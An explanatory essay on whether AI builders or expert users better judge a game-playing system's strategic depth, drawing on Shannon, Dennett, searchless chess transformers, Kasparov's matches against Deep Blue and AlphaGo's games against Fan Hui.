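# Do builders or expert users better judge an AI system's strategic depth?

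## What does it mean to judge an AI system's strategic depth?

An AI system's strategic depth is how much its choices depend on distant consequences, long-term trade-offs and an opponent's likely replies. Two groups are well placed to judge it. Builders design or train the system and can see its code, training data, logs or internal tests. Expert users know the domain, such as chess, Go or mathematics, and judge the system mainly by what it does. Red-teamers, who deliberately look for harmful or unexpected behaviour, count as expert users when they work from outside. The two groups can reach different conclusions about the same system, and it is not obvious which to believe.

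Outsiders were making such judgements before chess programs existed. In the nineteenth century, showmen exhibited Maelzel's Chess Automaton, a device that appeared to play chess by itself. The writer Edgar Allan Poe published an essay that tried to infer what was choosing the moves from how well the Automaton played. He assumed that a machine that always wins is no harder to design than one that sometimes wins, so when the Automaton sometimes lost, he concluded that a person was operating it. The mathematician Claude Shannon noted in *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) that Poe was right, since a chess master was hiding inside, but that his argument was unsound.

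### Performance, process and goals

It helps to keep three questions apart: how well a system performs, how it reaches its choices, and whether it pursues goals.

A system may do badly only because nobody has yet asked it in the right way. Capability therefore means what a system can do under the best conditions anyone has found, not what it does by default. Elicitation means finding the prompt, tools or further training that bring a capability out. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026), a paper on moving abilities from one model to another, is stricter and counts a capability as present only if average performance stays well above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. The paper also separates latent capabilities, which prompting or adjusting the model's internal activity can bring out, from absent ones, which need training. A user who has tried three prompts may easily mistake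 a latent capability for an absent one, and so may a builder.

Strategic depth does not strictly require look-ahead, which is working out future moves or steps before choosing the present one. People usually have look-ahead in mind when they call a system deep, but a network can also be trained to prefer moves that turn out well in the long run. Its choices then depend on distant consequences, even though it works out none of them during play.

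Agency is the degree to which a system's behaviour is explained by goals that it pursues by varying means. *Towards a Theory of AI Personhood* (2025) requires robust adaptation across a range of general environments, in the service of coherent goals. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) uses Kenton and colleagues' causal definition, in which agents are systems that would change their policy if they were aware that their decisions affected the world differently. A chess program fits these definitions awkwardly, because it can reach checkmate by many different routes but does nothing else.

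Game researchers use "strategic depth" in other senses, mostly to describe properties of a game. *Modern Techniques for Ancient Games* (2021) uses it to mean the number and complexity of the strategies that players can learn. *Depth, balancing, and limits of the Elo model* (2015) measures a game's depth by the longest chain of players in which each beats the next at least 60 per cent of the time. The paper notes that a contest over who was born first is very deep by this measure. *On the Complexity of Determinations* (2026) counts only the moves at which a player must choose among several equally good options. None of these measures describes a particular player's choices, which are what builders and expert users disagree about.

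### One move, two processes

In one chess position, White has a king on g1, a queen on c4, a knight on h6 and pawns on f2, g2 and h2. Black has a king on h8, a queen on a5, a rook on f8 and pawns on g7 and h7. White moves the queen to g8, next to the black king, giving check. The king cannot take the queen because the knight guards that square, so Black's only legal move is to take it with the rook. White's knight then moves to f7 and gives checkmate, because Black's own rook and pawns block the king's escape and no black piece can capture the knight.

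Imagine two programs that both find the queen move, so Black cannot tell them apart by their play. Program A tries every legal move for White, every reply for Black and every White move after that, and finds the checkmate. Program B is a network that scores moves without this search. It was trained on millions of games, in which this pattern (a smothered mate) appears often enough for the queen move to get a high score.

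If Black's queen stands on d7 instead of a5, it guards f7, and the same sacrifice loses a queen and then a knight. Program A rejects the move at once. Program B may still play it if its training never covered the exception, and an expert who saw that would learn something about how B chooses moves. But B may have learned the exception from other games and reject the move too, in which case the expert learns nothing from the altered position.

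Shannon described an extreme case, a machine with a "dictionary" that lists every possible chess position and the right move for each. He put the number of positions at roughly 10^43, so nobody will ever compile one, but such a machine would play perfectly without calculating anything. An observer could distinguish it from a perfect calculator by looking at its design, but not by watching it play, however many games they saw.

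### Search, networks and ratings

Program A uses tree search. If each position offers about b legal moves (the branching factor) and the program looks d half-moves ahead, it must examine about b^d positions. Shannon took 30 as a typical number of legal moves in chess. One move by each side then gives about a thousand possibilities, and a 40-move game gives 10^120. A machine that checked one variation per microsecond would take more than 10^90 years to calculate its first move.

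Programs therefore stop the search early and use an evaluation function to score the position they have reached. Shannon's function counted 9 for a queen, 5 for a rook, 3 for a bishop or knight and 1 for a pawn, with small corrections for weak pawns and mobility. The program then works backwards using a procedure called minimax, which assumes that White will pick the move with the highest score and Black the reply with the lowest. In Shannon's small example, White has three moves, and Black's best replies leave scores of +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the first. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) explains that much of this search is unnecessary. In the best case, a program can establish the value of a tree with a million end positions by looking at about a thousand of them, which lets it search twice as deep in the same time.

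A program's search horizon is the depth at which it stops calculating. In the smothered-mate position, a program that searches two half-moves ahead rejects the winning move because it calculates that the rook will take the queen, a loss of nine points. If it searches three half-moves ahead, it finds the mate. A horizon can also lead a program to play moves that look perverse. Suppose a program searches six half-moves ahead and finds that it will lose its queen on the sixth. If throwing away a rook delays that loss to the eighth, the loss is beyond the horizon, and the program gives up the rook without saving the queen.

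Newer programs replace the hand-written scores with trained networks. A policy network gives each legal move in a position a probability, and a value network estimates the chance of winning from a position. AlphaZero, a program from Google's AI laboratory DeepMind that learned chess by playing itself, combines both with a search. The search uses the policy network to choose which lines to follow and the value network to score the positions where they stop. Either network can also play alone, without a search.

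How much the search adds is a question about performance, and chess answers it with Elo ratings. A player rated D points below an opponent has an expected score per game of

1 / (1 + 10^(D/400)),

where a win counts one and a draw a half. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, ran a tournament at Google DeepMind in which AlphaZero with 400 simulated lines per move rated 2470 and its policy network alone rated 1777. The gap is 693 points, 10^(693/400) is about 54, and the expected score is 1/55, or fewer than two points in a hundred games. The value network alone, at 1992, would expect about six.

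A language model plays chess by continuing a text. It gives a probability to every possible next word or fragment of a word, and a program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats. If the text is the written record of a chess game, the natural continuation is a move. Ruoss and colleagues tested GPT-3.5-turbo-instruct, an OpenAI model, in this way, and it rated 1755 against other programs on the chess site Lichess. They left out GPT-4, another OpenAI model, because an earlier experimenter, Nicholas Carlini, had found that it struggled to finish a game without illegal moves. Carlini's result shows how GPT-4 performed under the conditions of the time, but it is less clear whether it also measured GPT-4's capability.

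### What each side can see

The two kinds of evidence look roughly like this.

| Evidence | What it could show | Where it gives out |
|---|---|---|
| **Builder:** architecture | Whether the system searches, how far, and what information it receives | What a trained network has learned to compute |
| **Builder:** training data | What the system could have copied, and what training rewarded | How it handles unfamiliar cases |
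| **Builder:** logs | Which lines a program examined before a given move | Anything nobody chose to record |
| **Builder:** internal tests | Performance under controlled conditions | Conditions nobody thought to try |
| **Builder:** network activity | Which internal signals change a choice | Usually covers a few cases at a time |
| **Expert user:** style | Stable preferences, such as giving up material for lasting pressure | Search and imitation can produce the same style |
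| **Expert user:** errors | Where foresight runs out | Needs a judge strong enough to recognise the error |
| **Expert user:** responses to probing | Whether a good choice survives a change in the problem | A correct response fits several explanations |

The main experiment in Ruoss and colleagues' paper covers several of these rows. The team used Stockfish 16, a chess engine that searches, to score every legal move in the positions of ten million human games, producing about 15 billion scores. They then trained a network of 270 million parameters to reproduce the scores. The network chooses a move by scoring each legal option and taking the highest, with no search built into the design. In fast games against people on Lichess, it earned a rating of 2895, which is grandmaster level.

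The team also recruited players of National Master strength and above to study its games. They described it as an aggressive player that "frequently sacrifices material for long-term strategic gain", and judged one sacrifice of a rook for a lesser piece correct. They also found weaknesses, including an unsound piece sacrifice that the human opponent failed to punish. In another game, the network gave a capture a high rating that differed sharply from Stockfish's, but on the next move its assessment changed to match. Most of its losses to other programs resulted from a single tactical blunder.

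The masters described the style well, but they could not have seen how the network produced it. Interpreting "long-term strategic gain" to mean that the network planned its way to the gain goes beyond what they could observe.

The engineers could explain oddities that must have puzzled the network's opponents. The network sometimes played aimlessly in completely won positions, and occasionally drew or lost them. This happened because the training scores gave every forced mate the same 100 per cent, whether it took three moves or five, so the network could drift from one plan to another. Its input described the current position and almost nothing of the game so far, so it also stumbled into draws by repetition, which anyone who had read the input format could have predicted without watching a game.

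The engineers could not tell from the design whether the network had learned some look-ahead of its own. They noted that a network might carry out successive steps of a calculation in successive layers. With the number of parameters held fixed, a small version solved 54.7 per cent of test puzzles with two layers and 81.3 per cent with sixteen, which is consistent with that idea but does not establish it. The absence of search also does not rule out strategic depth. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe and the Leela Chess Zero team, 2024) shows one of the team's networks finding the only move that reaches a fortress, a set-up that a weaker side can hold indefinitely, and correctly evaluating the position as a draw.

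Even measured performance depends on the opponent. The network that rated 2895 against people rated 2299 against other programs. Ruoss and colleagues offer three possible reasons: people resign lost games that programs play on, the two pools' ratings do not quite match, and programs punish tactical mistakes more severely. A grandmaster playing the network and an engineer testing it against Stockfish could honestly have reached estimates of its strength about 600 points apart.

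The last of the builder's sources, network activity, is also the newest. In *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*, Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied a policy network from Leela Chess Zero, an open project modelled on AlphaZero. Playing without search, the network solved 99.6 per cent of mate-in-one puzzles, 89.0 per cent of mates in three and 70.7 per cent of mates in five. The decline resembles a horizon, or limit on lookahead, but longer mates are also harder and, judging by how few the researchers could collect, rarer.

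In one position White had mate in one, but the network gave that move a probability of only 28.8 per cent, less than the 35.8 per cent it gave a pawn capture. When Lin and colleagues removed White's g2 pawn, which had no obvious bearing on the mate, the probability of the mating move rose to 91.7 per cent. A chess player could have discovered this by trial. The researchers then put the pawn back and switched off the internal signal that registers it, and the probability rose to 90.6 per cent. This second experiment requires access to the network's internals, and it links the failure to a specific part of the computation. Both results come from a single position, chosen because it was a good illustration.

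### Three ways to predict a machine

Builders and expert users also reason differently from what they see. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard account of this difference in *Intentional Systems* (1971), using a chess computer as his example. Someone who takes the physical stance predicts the machine's behavior from its physical state and the laws of nature. This is hopeless for predicting chess moves but works very well for predicting that an unplugged machine will do nothing. Someone who takes the design stance predicts what the machine will do from how it is meant to work, by following its program, and will be right unless something breaks. Someone who takes the intentional stance treats the machine as rational, ascribes information and goals to it, works out the best move given those, and expects that move.

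All three apply to the smothered-mate position. The player with Black sees the mate, assumes that a strong opponent will see it too, and expects the queen to move to g8. Program A's programmer could predict the same move by working through the search on paper for a few days. A technician could in principle predict it by measuring voltages in the hardware.

In 1971, Dennett wrote that one adopts the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman. He added that the best chess computers had become "too complex for even their own designers to view from the design stance", though people then wrote every line of a chess program by hand. The makers of a trained network understand far less about how it works, because nobody wrote its millions of internal numbers.

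Judges who take the design stance miss malfunctions, while those who take the intentional stance miss design flaws because they assume there are none. The machine's opponent in Dennett's example starts with a high regard for its rationality and lowers it as mistakes appear. Dennett also mentions in passing a difficulty that has grown since. To predict the best move, a player has to be able to find it, and a player weaker than the machine often can't. The opponent then has to guess at the purposes behind moves that nobody in the room fully understands. Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, was in roughly this situation against IBM's Deep Blue in 1997.

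Dennett declined to say whether the computer really had beliefs and desires, since for him it was enough that ascribing them gave good predictions. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, an essay on his later work, explains that whether a system is an agent depends on the observer, but how well treating it as one predicts its behaviour is an objective fact. As *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) describes, Orseau and colleagues turned this into a calculation of the probability that a system is better described as an "agent" than as a "device", though they tried it only in small grid-shaped worlds. Researchers disagree about how much predictive success shows. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) takes the usefulness of ascribing agency as good evidence that the agency is real, while *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) concludes that neither behaviour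 nor internal states allow an objective measurement of goal-directedness.

### Overlapping roles and a common test

Builders and expert users overlap more than the labels suggest. Makers of chess programs hire grandmasters, and AI laboratories employ mathematicians. The hand-made evaluation functions that Plaat describes contain knowledge supplied by people who know chess, and the teams behind the strongest programs spent years refining them. People who did not build a system can also study how it works inside. Lin and colleagues did not train the Leela network, but they could examine its internals because the project publishes them, and they asked three chess players to rate how consistent the internal signals looked. So "builder" and "expert user" are best understood as names for kinds of evidence, and one person may have both.

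The simplest test that favours neither builders nor expert users is whose judgement better predicts what the system does next, whether in the next move, the next match or the next problem that someone sets it. Running a copy of the system doesn't count, since that forecasts perfectly without any judgement. The prediction also has to be specific enough to fail. "It will play well" is a claim about performance. To test a claim about process, someone has to name beforehand a case in which the rival explanations predict different behaviour, such as the shifted queen, which would expose a program that has only learned the pattern. The masters and engineers who examined the DeepMind network would only partly meet this standard, because both groups were mostly explaining games that it had already played.

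## Did Kasparov or IBM's engineers understand Deep Blue better?

Garry Kasparov played two six-game matches against IBM's Deep Blue while he was world chess champion, winning in Philadelphia in February 1996 and losing in New York in May 1997. The matches test judgement better than most evidence does, because Kasparov had to stake games on what he thought the machine would do. IBM's engineers, chiefly Feng-hsiung Hsu, Murray Campbell and Joseph Hoane, could see how Deep Blue chose its moves.

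Deep Blue was a search program running on custom chips. The paper *Deep Blue* (Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, 2001) reports that the 1996 version had 216 chips and examined 50 to 100 million positions per second. The 1997 version had 480 chips and averaged 126 million positions per second in its longer searches. In three minutes it could examine every line to a depth of about 12 half-moves, and it followed forcing lines much further. Its evaluation function recognised about 8,000 patterns, and people had set most of their values by hand.

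### The pawn sacrifice of 1996

In the first game in Philadelphia, which Kasparov lost, Deep Blue had White and on move 23 pushed a pawn to d5, where Black could take it. In an essay for Time magazine after the match, Kasparov called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". It broke up Black's pawns and opened the board in front of a slightly exposed king. He saw no forced way for White to regain the pawn, but his instinct was that White probably would, and with a better position. He thought he might have played the move himself but that a computer never would, because computers judge positions mainly by counting material and can't see what a change in the pawn structure will mean much later. He wrote that he could feel, and even smell, "a new kind of intelligence across the table".

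Kasparov later learned that Deep Blue had calculated as far as the recovery of the pawn, which he put at six moves later, though he probably meant half-moves. *Man vs Machine*, a page on Kasparov's website, lists the game's moves, and White's queen takes a black pawn on move 26, exactly six half-moves after the push. That was well within Deep Blue's search horizon, so it calculated no net loss of material.

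Kasparov's view of Deep Blue was therefore mostly right, although his prediction was wrong. He underestimated how far it could calculate, and so how many of the moves that grandmasters make on instinct it could find by calculation.

Kasparov then asked whether a computer that makes the same move as he would, but for completely different reasons, has made an "intelligent" move. He called this a philosophical question that he had no time to answer. The reasons still mattered to him in practice, because they lead to different moves in other positions. For example, a machine that gives up a pawn only when it can calculate winning it back won't make the positional sacrifices that a human player would make without that calculation.

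Kasparov said he was reassured once he understood this, and he planned the remaining games around it. He avoided giving the computer a concrete goal to calculate towards, such as winning material or attacking the king, because without one it played aimlessly. In one game he slightly changed the order of moves in a well-known opening. Deep Blue could no longer match the position to its stored games, so it started calculating and found no good plan. A human opponent would have ignored the change and carried on. Kasparov won three of the last five games and drew two, for a final score of 4–2.

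This is Kasparov's own account of a match he won, and he may have made it neater than the events were. He also seems to have overrated the machine at first. In *The Last Human Champion?*, a July 1996 magazine article, Chabris reports that Kasparov called Deep Blue's win a masterpiece, while the grandmaster Yasser Seirawan asked how Kasparov could have played such a horrible game. But Chabris's description of the later games fits Kasparov's explanation. By the end of the sixth game, Deep Blue was a pawn ahead but its pieces could barely move.

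The engineers were worse at forecasting Deep Blue's play. According to Chabris, they could read every line of the program and trace every pathway in the chips, but they could rarely predict how it would play in a given position. In the fifth game, Kasparov offered a draw after 23 moves. Deep Blue's evaluation slightly favoured Kasparov, but the team declined after a long debate, partly because they wanted to learn more about their machine. Deep Blue then played several weak moves in a row and lost.

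Kasparov had an advantage because he knew a fact about how Deep Blue worked and, as a grandmaster, could sense which positions would make it matter. The engineers knew far more such facts but were not strong enough players to exploit them. Kasparov does not say who told him about the calculation.

### The random move of 1997

Kasparov won the first game of the rematch. On move 44, in an already lost position, Deep Blue moved a rook to d1 for no apparent reason, and its team resigned a move later. Fifteen years later, a story became popular that a bug had made Deep Blue choose the move at random, and that Kasparov mistook it for deep calculation and lost the match because of the shock.

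The bug is well documented. In Foo's radio report *Kasparov vs. Deep Blue*, Campbell said the machine had been calculating a move that would prolong the game as long as possible, then switched at the last second to a completely different and very bad one. Hsu's book *Behind Deep Blue* also mentions the bug. A reader who quotes the book in the forum thread *Did a bug in Deep Blue lead to Kasparov's defeat?* found a remark that Hoane had already fixed the bug behind the last move of game one. The reader also found an earlier case, in which a smaller version of the machine gave up a pawn at random against the grandmaster Larry Christiansen. The team traced that error to the code that managed the machine's thinking time.

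The evidence about Kasparov's reaction is much thinner. Campbell told Foo only that he had heard that Kasparov's team stayed up that night analysing the move. The claim that Kasparov took it for a sign of superior intelligence comes from the statistician Nate Silver, whose book *The Signal and the Noise* (2012) made the story famous. Campbell says only that the bug "may have made Kasparov misunderstand the capabilities of Deep Blue", in a passage from the book that a reader copied onto the Chessgames page *Deep Blue (Computer)*. Kasparov's aide Mig Greengard told Foo that Kasparov thought the idea ridiculous and said the move had no effect on his play. Kasparov had a motive to deny it, to protect his pride, but Campbell was guessing about what Kasparov thought.

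Newspapers and magazines then linked the bug to the wrong game. Finley (2012) wrote in *Did a Computer Bug Help Deep Blue Beat Kasparov?* that accounts differed on whether the move caused by the bug ended the first game or came early in the second. Finley also took Seirawan's praise for "an incredibly refined move, of defending while ahead" to refer to that move. But Deep Blue was not ahead at move 44 of the first game, and Seirawan's words fit a bishop move in the second game that was unrelated to the bug. TIME repeated the mistake, suggesting that the bug produced the move that led Kasparov to accuse IBM of cheating.

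If Kasparov's team did spend the night looking for a deep reason, it was sensible to do so. In the Computer History Museum's *Oral History of Murray Campbell* (2006), Campbell recalled many cases in which a move upset the engineers themselves, who assumed it was a bug, investigated at length and found that every alternative was worse. As the program improved, a strange move was "almost always a good move rather than a bug". He suggested that chess players have mental "censors" that discard most moves before any conscious thought. These work very well, but they occasionally reject a good move that a searching program finds.

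Someone who could see only the moves would usually have been right to assume that an odd move had a purpose. That assumption was wrong for move 44, and only people with access to the program could find out why.

### The bishop move

The move that led to the accusation came the next day, in the second game. This time Deep Blue had White. By move 36 it had both rooks on the a-file, at the left edge of the board, and Black's pieces were cramped. White could attack Black's weak pawns on a6 and b5 by moving its queen to b6. Grandmasters in the audience expected this, according to The Independent's chess column.

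The drawback appears a few moves later. *Deep Blue's cheating move* (Silver, 2015) reproduces grandmaster John Nunn's notes from the time. In them, White wins two pawns, the first with a pawn and the second with the queen, and Black then pushes a pawn from e5 to e4. This opens a diagonal for Black's bishop on d6 and clears e5 for Black's queen, so that both point towards White's king. Black is two pawns down but has real counterplay.

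Deep Blue first exchanged a pair of pawns on b5. On move 37 it could again have played its queen to b6, but it put its bishop on e4, directly in front of the pawn that Black needed to push. Black's bishop stayed shut in, and Deep Blue could improve its position without hurrying.

In *IBM Owes Mankind a Rematch*, his second essay for Time, Kasparov said that the machine had turned down a decisive short-term advantage and shown "a very human sense of danger", and he thought the moment might deserve a Nobel Prize. But after the third game of the match, he had suggested that human players might have been making moves for Deep Blue. His colleagues Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich were also suspicious, though they admit in *A new era* that they had no solid evidence. They write that Deep Blue played the first game like an ordinary computer, focused on winning material, and the second with a positional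 skill that few grandmasters have. It had also spent 15 minutes on one move when it normally took three or four.

Programmers found the same facts unremarkable. Schaeffer and Plaat, computer scientists who were not on IBM's team, explain in *Kasparov versus Deep Blue* (1997) that Deep Blue took so long because its first choice, the queen move, "failed low".

A program like Deep Blue searches a position several times, going half a move deeper on each pass. To save work, it starts each pass by checking whether the score is still within a range around the previous one. Suppose that at a depth of ten half-moves, the queen move looks worth a pawn and a half to White. If the search at eleven finds a reply for Black that brings the score below the range, the move has failed low. This is evidence that the move is worse than it seemed, but it doesn't show how much worse, and the program may not have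 compared the alternatives at the new depth.

This is a bad time to stop, so Deep Blue could extend its search, according to Campbell and colleagues. The normal time for each move was roughly the time left divided by the number of moves left. If the best move might be failing low when that time ran out, or had already lost 15 points or more on the machine's internal scale, the search continued until it resolved the problem or had used about a third of the remaining time. Kasparov's side thought that a long pause before a subtle move looked like people conferring, but a chess programmer would expect the same pause whenever the search began to find problems with an attractive move.

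According to Schaeffer and Plaat, Deep Blue's search went deep enough to find that the queen move won material but gave Kasparov significant compensation, while the bishop move kept the gains without giving him that compensation.

Some details of this account are uncertain. Schaeffer and Plaat put the 15-minute pause at the bishop move, while Khodarkovsky and Shamkovich put it before move 35. Mader (2006), in *Game 2, IBM Kasparov vs. Deep Blue, move 36.axb5*, read IBM's logs and found that Deep Blue spent almost seven minutes on the pawn exchange at move 36. Campbell and colleagues support the central point about depth. They ran a small version of Deep Blue on the position before the bishop move and estimated that its longest lines reached 29 to 39 half-moves by the twelfth pass. However, they report only depths, not the scores that would show the queen move failing.

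The logs should have settled the argument but did not. Kasparov asked for printouts during the match and still did not have the complete set weeks later. IBM put the logs on its website about three years after the match, by Mader's estimate. In a comment on Albert Silver's article, a reader quotes Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who worked for IBM on Deep Blue, as saying that the logs show every move as the machine's preferred choice just before it was played. The reader objects that IBM could have edited the logs, and that only a demonstration would have proved anything. IBM had dismantled the machine by then. That objection can't be resolved from the logs alone, but most of it can be resolved using other chess programs.

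### What later programs found

In *Deep Blue - Kasparov, 1997 game 2*, a long-running TalkChess forum discussion, Corbit and other programmers tested several programs on the disputed moves, as Mader and Albert Silver did. Scores in the table are in pawns, and positive scores favour White.

| Program | Position | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rebel 8 (1996) | Move 37 | Finds the bishop move within an hour, on an emulated old PC | Corbit |
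| Fritz 5.32 | Move 37 | Does not find the bishop move | Corbit |
| Fritz 9 | Move 36 | Prefers the queen move, but its score falls from +2.00 to +1.04 in 21 hours | Mader |
| Deep Shredder 9 | Move 36 | Prefers the queen move, but its score falls from +1.39 to +0.52 in 47 hours | Mader |
| Komodo 8 | Move 36 | Prefers the pawn exchange, at +0.84 | Silver |
| Stockfish 14.1 | Move 37 | Bishop move +2.28, queen move +0.64 | Corbit |

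Mader estimated that Deep Blue had examined about 55 billion positions before exchanging pawns. Fritz and Shredder each examined more than that and had nine more years of programming advances, yet they still chose the queen move, which troubled him. But the falling scores support Schaeffer and Plaat. Both programs scored the queen move lower as they searched deeper, which is what programmers mean when they say a move keeps failing low.

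Rebel's result most weakens the accusation because a program on sale before the match could find the bishop move on its own. The contributor who ran Rebel had not worked out how long the search would have taken on a computer of the time. He suspected that Kasparov's idea of what computers could do came largely from Fritz, a program known for grabbing pawns.

The bishop move was also less remarkable than it seemed. Komodo's analysis in Albert Silver's article shows that White could have moved the queen to b6 on move 36 and kept a strong advantage by playing the bishop to e4 next. Taking the second pawn instead would have been a mistake.

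Kasparov eventually conceded in his memoir *Deep Thinking*, quoted in the TalkChess discussion, that he had been wrong about what mattered most and owed the Deep Blue team an apology. He added that within five years commercial programs could reproduce all of Deep Blue's best moves, but Mader's tests suggest that they took longer to reproduce the pawn exchange.

However, Kasparov had noticed a real human influence on the position, because people had put a great deal of chess knowledge into the machine before the game. After the 1996 match, the engineers decided that Deep Blue searched well enough and spent most of the following year on its evaluation function. Many of the patterns they added addressed faults they had seen in the games against Kasparov and in test games against Benjamin.

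One pattern gave rooks behind their own pawn about half the credit for an open file if the pawn could open the file by capturing an enemy pawn. Campbell and colleagues say that this was "of critical importance" in the second game. From move 25 to move 36, White kept both rooks behind a pawn on a4 that could capture on b5 at any time. The evaluation function was giving the rooks credit for a file that White had not yet opened, though the delay looked like patience to a grandmaster.

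Some of Deep Blue's opening play also came from human games. It had a database of 700,000 grandmaster games, which it used to give a bonus to moves that strong players had chosen. Campbell and colleagues cite this game as an example of the database at work. The Independent's columnist was wrong to think that Deep Blue had created its strategy "from first principles".

Kasparov's camp also suspected that IBM had altered the program overnight. Hsu's book apparently supports this in part. The forum reader who found its remark about the bug says Hsu also discusses other changes the team debated, including one involving potential open files. So Kasparov's opponent was still a computer, but it may well have changed somewhat since the day before.

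### The resignation

The game ended on move 45, when Deep Blue attacked Black's queen with a rook and Kasparov resigned. Analysts on the internet soon announced that he could have drawn. Black moves the queen to e3, close to White's king, lets White take the bishop on d6, and then moves the rook to e8. White can't stop the black queen from giving endless checks, which draw the game. This was possible only because Deep Blue had put its king on the wrong square a move earlier. Kasparov's team waited until lunch the next day to tell him. He thought for five minutes and agreed that he had missed the draw.

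Kasparov explained the decision in his second Time essay. "I trusted the machine's calculations", he wrote, and he assumed that it would not have overlooked such an escape. Years later, Campbell offered Foo the same explanation as his own theory, adding that nobody would know unless Kasparov said so. Greengard agreed. He said that against a human, Kasparov would have thought his opponent might have miscalculated and would have tried the escape, but "the computer gets the benefit of the doubt".

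Kasparov's trust was misplaced because Deep Blue did not search every line equally far. Schaeffer and Plaat judge that the consequences of the bishop move lay within its search horizon and the draw slightly beyond it. Endless checks are especially awkward for a searching program because it detects the draw only if the position repeats before the search stops. Otherwise, it scores the position as good for White, who has won a bishop. Kasparov had watched the machine handle one long-term problem superbly and concluded that it would not miss a tactical one. Greengard said that Kasparov's team could not understand how something could "play like God, then play like an idiot in the same game".

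Kasparov may have been less wrong about the position than people thought. In the TalkChess discussion, one programmer recalled that he and several others ran every computer they had for a whole night to convince everyone that the position was drawn, and that at least two programs confirmed the draw after nearly a day of searching. Another, Uri Blass, thought those programs were mistaken and that White keeps an advantage after returning the extra bishop. He offered to play White by correspondence to prove it. They did not settle the disagreement. Even if Blass is right, Kasparov resigned a position that he could have made very difficult for his opponent. He didn't check whether he could draw because he assumed that Deep Blue already had.

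### Forecasts of the match

Deep Blue won the match by 3½ to 2½. Three of the six games were draws, and Kasparov lost the last game in 19 moves after an opening blunder. Most experts had expected him to score at least four points. A University of Alberta (1997) account of the match gives its author's own pre-match prediction as 4–2 to Kasparov.

Campbell's forecast was closer. In Scientific American's *20 Years after Deep Blue* (2017), he recalled being confident that the machine had improved a lot since 1996, but he thought a drawn match was the most likely result and still expected one going into the last game. The match would have finished 3–3 if Kasparov had drawn the second game and the other results had stayed the same. Campbell was speaking twenty years later, and people tend to remember their forecasts as more accurate than they were, but he would have had little reason to invent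 a forecast of a draw after winning.

The result is weak evidence of whether Kasparov or Deep Blue was stronger. By the Elo formula, 3½ points out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 58 rating points, and six games are far too few to distinguish that lead from equal strength. Schaeffer and Plaat thought that Kasparov had played the better chess and failed to take his chances. They also blamed his preparation. He had refused to believe that Deep Blue could be much better than the programs he could buy, and he played the slow, cautious chess conventionally recommended against computers. By his own account, this worked perfectly in the first game but not in any later game.

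Kasparov had much less information about his opponent than in an ordinary match. IBM had prepared in secret, and what he had learned about Deep Blue in 1996 was out of date. Knowing how it played had helped him win in Philadelphia, but in New York that knowledge made him slow to notice that its play had changed.

Benjamin made the best forecast of the match. He had beaten an early, smaller version of Deep Blue 2–0 in a secret training match, and IBM then hired him. He worked on the machine full-time from August 1996. Campbell remembered him coming in every day, playing games against it and sending the engineers notes on suspicious moves, including moves it had considered only for an instant. The engineers then looked for the cause, which was sometimes the search and sometimes the evaluation function. In other cases, the move was good and Benjamin was wrong.

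After Kasparov won the first game in New York, almost everyone predicted a rout. Benjamin was disappointed, because his testing had convinced him that Deep Blue could play much better, and the next day it did. He had a grandmaster's understanding of the moves and, unlike Kasparov, months of access to the machine.

The engineers were right about how Deep Blue chose its moves in every case that anyone has been able to check, and Campbell judged its strength better than the chess world did. The engineers were less successful at predicting its next move. Campbell advised opponents to play reasonable moves rather than try to predict or model the machine. Kasparov won in 1996 because he ignored that advice. After losing in 1997, he challenged IBM to a ten-game rematch and asked to see the logs of ten Deep Blue games against a neutral opponent beforehand. IBM declined the rematch.

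## What did Go professionals and Go programmers each miss?

Deep Blue's engineers had set most of its chess knowledge by hand. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016, had learned most of its Go knowledge in training, so its makers could not look up why it preferred a particular move. Outside experts had more to study than Kasparov had before his rematch with Deep Blue, because DeepMind published five of AlphaGo's games six weeks before the match with Lee.

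In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and a player captures a group by filling every empty point next to it. Whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. *Mastering the game of Go with deep neural networks and tree search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) gives about 250 legal moves per position and 150 moves per game, compared with 35 and 80 for chess. Searches like Deep Blue's had never worked well in Go.

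AlphaGo combined a policy network and a value network with a search, as AlphaZero later did. DeepMind trained the policy network to predict strong players' moves in 160,000 online games, and the value network to predict the winner of games AlphaGo played against itself. AlphaGo's search judged positions using both the value network and fast simulated games played from those positions.

### Ten games against Fan Hui

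In October 2015, AlphaGo played the European champion Fan Hui in private. Fan, who held the second-lowest of the nine professional ranks, said afterwards in an interview carried by Scientific American that he had expected to win. He lost all five formal games but won two of five informal games with less thinking time, so DeepMind knew before challenging Lee that a lower-ranked professional could sometimes beat AlphaGo in fast games.

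Five wins in a row are weaker evidence than they seem. Suppose AlphaGo beats Fan with the same probability p in every game. It then wins all five with probability p^5. The 95 per cent lower bound on p is the value at which a clean sweep would happen only one time in twenty:

p = 0.05^(1/5) ≈ 0.55.

By the Elo formula, a player who scores 55 per cent is only about 34 points stronger than the opponent. A program barely better than Fan could have won 5–0 with some luck. If the informal games count too, the score is 8–2 and the lower bound on AlphaGo's win rate falls to about 49 per cent, which doesn't rule out that the two were equally strong.

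Silver and colleagues used AlphaGo's ten games against Fan to connect the programs' ratings with his. They rated the version that played him at 3140 and Fan at 2908, a gap that predicts AlphaGo would win about 79 per cent of their games. AlphaGo won eight of the ten, which fits the prediction but can't confirm it, because the ratings already reflect those games. All the other games in the calculation were between programs, and AlphaGo on a single machine had won 494 of 495 against its rivals. Silver and colleagues nevertheless wrote that AlphaGo played at the level of the strongest human players, though it had never faced anyone stronger than Fan.

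### What the professionals saw

The score was little guide to how AlphaGo would do against Lee, so Go players looked at the quality of the moves. In *AlphaGo v Fan Hui match*, Manning, the referee, describes a game in which AlphaGo gave away a very large corner for too little in return, then made a "particularly crass" move in another corner where its stones could not survive. Fan should have won from there, but he overreached a few moves later.

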